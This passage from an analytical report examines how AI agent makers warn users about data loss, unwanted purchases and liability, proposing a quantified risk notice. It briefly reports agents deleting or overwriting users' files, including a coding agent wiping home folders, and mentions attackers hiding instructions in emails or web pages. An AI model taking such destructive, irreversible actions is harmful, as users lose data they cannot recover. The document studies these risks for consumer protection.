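A clear notice doesn't help people who don't look at it. In *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong sent 60 people simulated phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to steal passwords. When the browser blocked the fraudulent page and required a response, 79% of participants heeded the warning. When a warning appeared without interrupting them, only one participant heeded it. By that standard, a safety page on a company's help site is a very weak warning, because users have to go looking for it.

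Interruptions lose their effect if they come too often. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) reports brain scans of people looking at computer warnings repeatedly. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time someone saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell much less if the warning looked different each time.

*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and responded to permission warnings. They heeded the standard warnings less and less, while warnings whose appearance varied kept most of their effect. In a laboratory part of the study, attention partly recovered from one day to the next, so a rest from warnings helps a little. Anthropic's testers likewise refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

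Some people never understood the warnings. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before every installation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) found that 17% of people paid attention to these lists, and only 3% of 308 survey respondents answered all three questions about their meaning correctly. Changing the colour of a prompt would not have helped people who didn't understand it. Some users will likewise not understand what they are approving when an agent asks to run "setup.py".

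People don't ignore all browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million of them in *Alice in Warningland*. Users clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. For warnings about a site's security certificate, which are often false alarms, they clicked through 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice a prominent button and the option to continue harder to find. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie et al., 2015) reports that the share of users who chose the safe option rose by nearly 30 percentage points, but that most people still didn't understand the threat. If an agent's maker designed its warnings the same way, fewer people would lose files, but those who clicked through wouldn't be giving informed consent.

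Together, these studies support showing a full notice when a user first connects her files or accounts, and interrupting her later only for actions that are hard to undo. These interruptions should describe the effect ("This deletes 15,000 photos, and there is no other copy") and could vary in appearance. But the software would first have to know whether another copy exists.

### What companies tell users now

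The most practical advice comes from Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for people who let Claude work on their files and apps. It recommends keeping backups, giving Claude a dedicated folder and approving actions manually when mistakes would be hard to undo. It also advises against scheduling purchases or messages to run while the user is away. Anthropic promises that Claude always asks before permanently deleting files, but the promise doesn't mention overwriting, which was slightly more common than deletion in the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected.

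Anthropic describes the size of the risk only by writing that the chances of an attack are "still non-zero", which would be true of 1 in 3 or 1 in 3 billion. The phrase refers to attackers who hide instructions in emails or web pages, whereas Claude's own mistakes caused Davidov's and William Baude's losses. Anthropic acknowledges on the same page that Claude can make mistakes, but doesn't indicate how often.

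Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) states that users should not rely on any of Claude's actions without independently confirming their accuracy. The help page more realistically tells users not to expect to check every command, so a user who follows it could be ignoring the contract.

ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, can use websites through a cloud browser. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the product is designed to ask before making payments or bookings, or taking other actions that could be hard to reverse. It also says the safeguards "do not eliminate every risk". *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI's help page for the discontinued product that ChatGPT Work replaced, contains almost the same sentence, so a user can't tell from either whether the risk has gone up or down.

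The settings in OpenAI's desktop app include a more specific warning that full access, which lets ChatGPT edit any file without approval, "significantly increases the risk of data loss", according to TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* Users can tell from this what the harm is and how to avoid it, but they can't judge the increase without knowing the ordinary risk. In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its coding agent had wiped files on some Macs where full access was on, after mistaking the user's home folder for a temporary one. TechFinitive's reviewer found that on the default setting, ChatGPT asked for permission "to an almost irritating level", and people who are asked that often learn to stop reading the prompts.

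OpenAI also puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features that connect its products to the internet (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* explains that the industry's protections do not yet fully address some of the risks, and that some users may be comfortable with those risks. "Elevated" has the same weakness as "increases", because it could describe a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

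The table checks these help pages, settings and terms against the list at the start of this section.

| | Claude | ChatGPT Work |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Deleted files, unwanted messages and purchases | Lost data, unwanted payments and commitments |
| Chance over a period of use | Not given | Not given |
| Uncertainty | Not given | Not given |
| Whether the loss can be undone | Identifies actions that are hard to undo, but not how to recover from them | Same |
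| Who pays | Mostly the user | Mostly the user |
| What lowers the risk | Backups, limited access, manual approval | Confirmation requests, default permissions, checking results |

Google gives users of its Gemini agents similar warnings. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does when it browses for them, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled task from doing something unintended. Before Spark's release, Android Authority reported on a leaked first-use screen, which warned that Spark might sometimes share sensitive information or buy things without asking. If the released product kept that screen, new users will see the warning when they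 first use Spark.

Mistral is much more reassuring about its own agent. Its *Safety and approvals* says, "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off on it." Users who believe this have little reason to keep a backup. The assurance depends on the software recognising every important action, and on users understanding what they approve.

### Who bears the loss

Anthropic's terms make users responsible for all of Claude's actions and provide the service "solely at your own risk". To the extent the law allows, Anthropic excludes liability for damages and caps any remaining liability at the greater of $100 and six months' fees. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, exclude liability for lost data and cap liability at the greater of $100 and twelve months' fees for the service. Loyal Agents' *Express disclaimer*, a comparison of companies' terms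 from April 2026, gives Google's cap as the greater of $200 and twelve months' fees.

For someone who pays 20 dollars a month and loses 10,000 dollars, the most she could recover under these caps is:

| Company | Cap | Share of a 10,000-dollar loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 120 dollars | 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 240 dollars | 2.4% |
| Google | 240 dollars | 2.4% |

These figures are limits on what she could recover, and she would first have to show that the company was liable. Under consumer law in some places, she may be able to recover more.

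Users can also be made to pay when an agent harms someone else. Anthropic's terms require users to cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of Claude's actions. If an agent sends a damaging email and the recipient sues Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay. The equivalent clause in OpenAI's terms applies only to businesses and organisations.

Loyal Agents found that the consumer terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all shifted risk to the user, and that paying for a subscription made little difference. None of the companies accepted a duty to act loyally or carefully on the user's behalf. But a company that builds an agent on another company's model could accept these duties in its own contract, even if the model's developer doesn't.

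Investors have more legal protection than users against incomplete warnings. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the companies' SEC filings. In half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk more often for system failures and attacks (67%), probably because these can cost them money. Meta's annual report in January 2026, for example, mentioned "errors, and other issues related to AI agents".

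A filing that lists a type of risk doesn't show how likely a user is to lose her files. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, so a notice based on their reports would greatly understate the risk.

### A sample notice

Suppose an imaginary agent has completed 30,000 test runs without a catastrophic failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 per run. Someone who makes about three requests a day makes roughly 1,000 in a year. At the upper bound, her chance of at least one catastrophic failure in that time is about 9.5%. A notice based on this evidence might read:

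> This agent can delete or overwrite your files, send messages and spend your money, and some of these actions can't be undone. It caused no serious permanent losses in 30,000 test tasks, but that isn't enough testing to rule out a small risk. If 1,000 people each gave it three tasks a day for a year, and their tasks were like our tests, we would expect between 0 and 95 of them to have a serious loss, and the other 905 to 1,000 to have none. You can restore files for 30 days, but you may not be able to take back messages or payments. We refund up to 500 dollars of payments you didn't authorise, and you bear all other losses. The safest protection for your files is a backup that the agent can't reach, which you can set up now.

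This notice covers all six points, but "serious" is vague, because a 500-dollar loss is serious for some people and not for others. Some readers will take the middle of the range, about 48 people, as the company's best guess, and others will remember only the 95. The notice also leaves out the confidence level, but adding "with 95% confidence" next to "95 people" would confuse many readers.

The assumption about tasks is hard for readers to check. Someone whose disk contains links like Craig's may not know that the links matter. The notice should at least describe the tests, for example as "ordinary documents on new computers, with no payments over 50 dollars". It also needs a date and a model version, because an update could change the failure rate.

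At about 150 words, the notice is too long for most people to read when they are trying to start a task. A company could show one sentence about the harm and one about how likely it is each year, and put the rest behind a link. It could also turn the backup on by default, which would protect even people who don't read the notice.

### Three descriptions of the same evidence

Companies can describe the same 30,000 runs in very different ways:

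| Description | How it follows from the test | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| "No failures seen in 30,000 runs" | This is the result itself | The agent doesn't fail |
| "Below 1 in 10,000 per run" | 95% upper bound, by the rule of three | The risk is too small to worry about |
| "Up to about 1 in 10 over 1,000 runs" | The same bound, over a year of use | The agent is dangerous |

The impressions in the last column are predictions, since nobody seems to have tested these three descriptions on readers. The seat-belt study's results are consistent with these predictions, although its groups also read different arguments.

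All three descriptions are accurate but incomplete. Readers can't tell from "No failures seen" how much 30,000 runs can prove. Few readers of "Below 1 in 10,000 per run" will work out how the risk accumulates. "Up to about 1 in 10" is the highest rate that fits the test reasonably well, but readers could easily mistake it for the expected one. An agent that fails once in 43,000 runs would have an even chance of passing this test without a failure, and its yearly risk would be 2.3%. One that fails once in a million runs would almost certainly pass, and its yearly risk would be 0.1%.

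A company that wanted to reassure people could report "no failures seen", and a critic could report "up to about 1 in 10", without either saying anything false. A rule requiring both the test result and the yearly range would make this kind of selective reporting harder.

### Research on similar notices

No one seems to have published a test of a notice like this with people who use agents. The closest research is about other digital risks. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026), 44 Reddit users considered a tool that estimates how easily strangers could identify them from a post. It might tell a writer that 11 million people fit her description. Participants completed comic strips about people using the tool. The tool made the risk seem greater in 74% of the outcomes they imagined, and the character avoided being identified in 79 of the 132 stories.

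Some participants also imagined characters becoming anxious or censoring themselves unnecessarily. Krsek and colleagues recommend explaining where a number comes from and suggesting what to do about it. The sample notice does both, but the study shows only how people think a character would react.

*Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) tested an interactive map of the risks and benefits of facial recognition with 140 people who reflected the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. Participants found the map easier to use and more balanced than a visual display from the AI Incident Database. This is some evidence that ordinary people like a display that includes benefits and precautions as well as dangers. But they were judging a technology in general, not deciding whether to give an agent access to their own files.

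A direct test would be fairly easy because a company wouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe. It could show each new user one of the three descriptions or the full notice, chosen at random, then ask them to estimate their yearly risk and say who would pay for a loss. It could also record whether they set up a backup. If one version raised the share of users who set up a backup from 20% to 30%, about 300 people per version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company should also check again after a month, since people may forget the notice as they get used to the agent.

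### The case against numbers

One objection is that a figure such as "0 to 95 in 1,000" looks more exact than it is. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar problem in arguments that an AI system is safe. For a small argument with seven independent parts, Barrett, Fox and colleagues needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion.

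The sample notice also depends on assumptions, such as that the tests resemble real use, that testers noticed every loss, and that the model hasn't changed. If the company is 90% sure of each, and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is only 73%. The 95% upper bound accounts for the limited number of runs but not for the chance that an assumption is wrong.

However, a company that calls its agent "low risk" instead of giving a number relies on the same doubtful assumptions and makes them harder to question. A rounded range is a weaker claim than "safe", and Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can hold a weaker claim with more confidence. They also found that trying to put numbers on confidence can improve the safety argument, even when the numbers are hard to defend. For example, a company that tries may find that it can't say how closely its tests resemble real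 use, and that it needs to fix this.

Numbers could also frighten people away from a useful product. If the imaginary agent fails once in a million runs, about 1 user in 1,000 will have a serious loss each year, but the notice gives a figure of up to 95 in 1,000. Someone might refuse an agent that would save her five hours a week because the company hasn't tested it enough. This worry is reasonable, especially for new agents. A company can lower the upper limit by testing more, and 300,000 clean runs would bring it from 95 down to about 10. Vague words also don't necessarily cause less alarm than numbers, as the patients who read "rare" showed.

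The most serious objection is that a notice can shift responsibility to users. Once a company has published the odds of failure, it can argue that anyone who lost files had been warned. Few people in Li and colleagues' survey thought users should have to deal with harms from generative AI. Most users can do little to make an agent safer beyond limiting its access and keeping backups.

But users already bear most of the loss under current terms, without being told the failure rate. Publishing failure rates might also push companies to improve. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. But they also cite companies' cybersecurity warnings, which used to be associated with later breaches. That link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings whatever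 their actual risk. A required notice about agents could become equally uninformative if every company used the same wording, but a required failure rate with a description of the tests would be harder to copy.

Companies could also answer the objection by compensating users for more of their losses. If an agent fails once in a million runs and each failure costs 10,000 dollars, covering a user for 1,000 runs a year would cost the company about 10 dollars. If it fails once in 10,000 runs, the same cover would cost about 1,000 dollars. A company that offered this cover cheaply would show users that it believed its own low estimate of the failure rate. However, it would have to guard against false claims, and compensation does little for a user who has lost family photographs.
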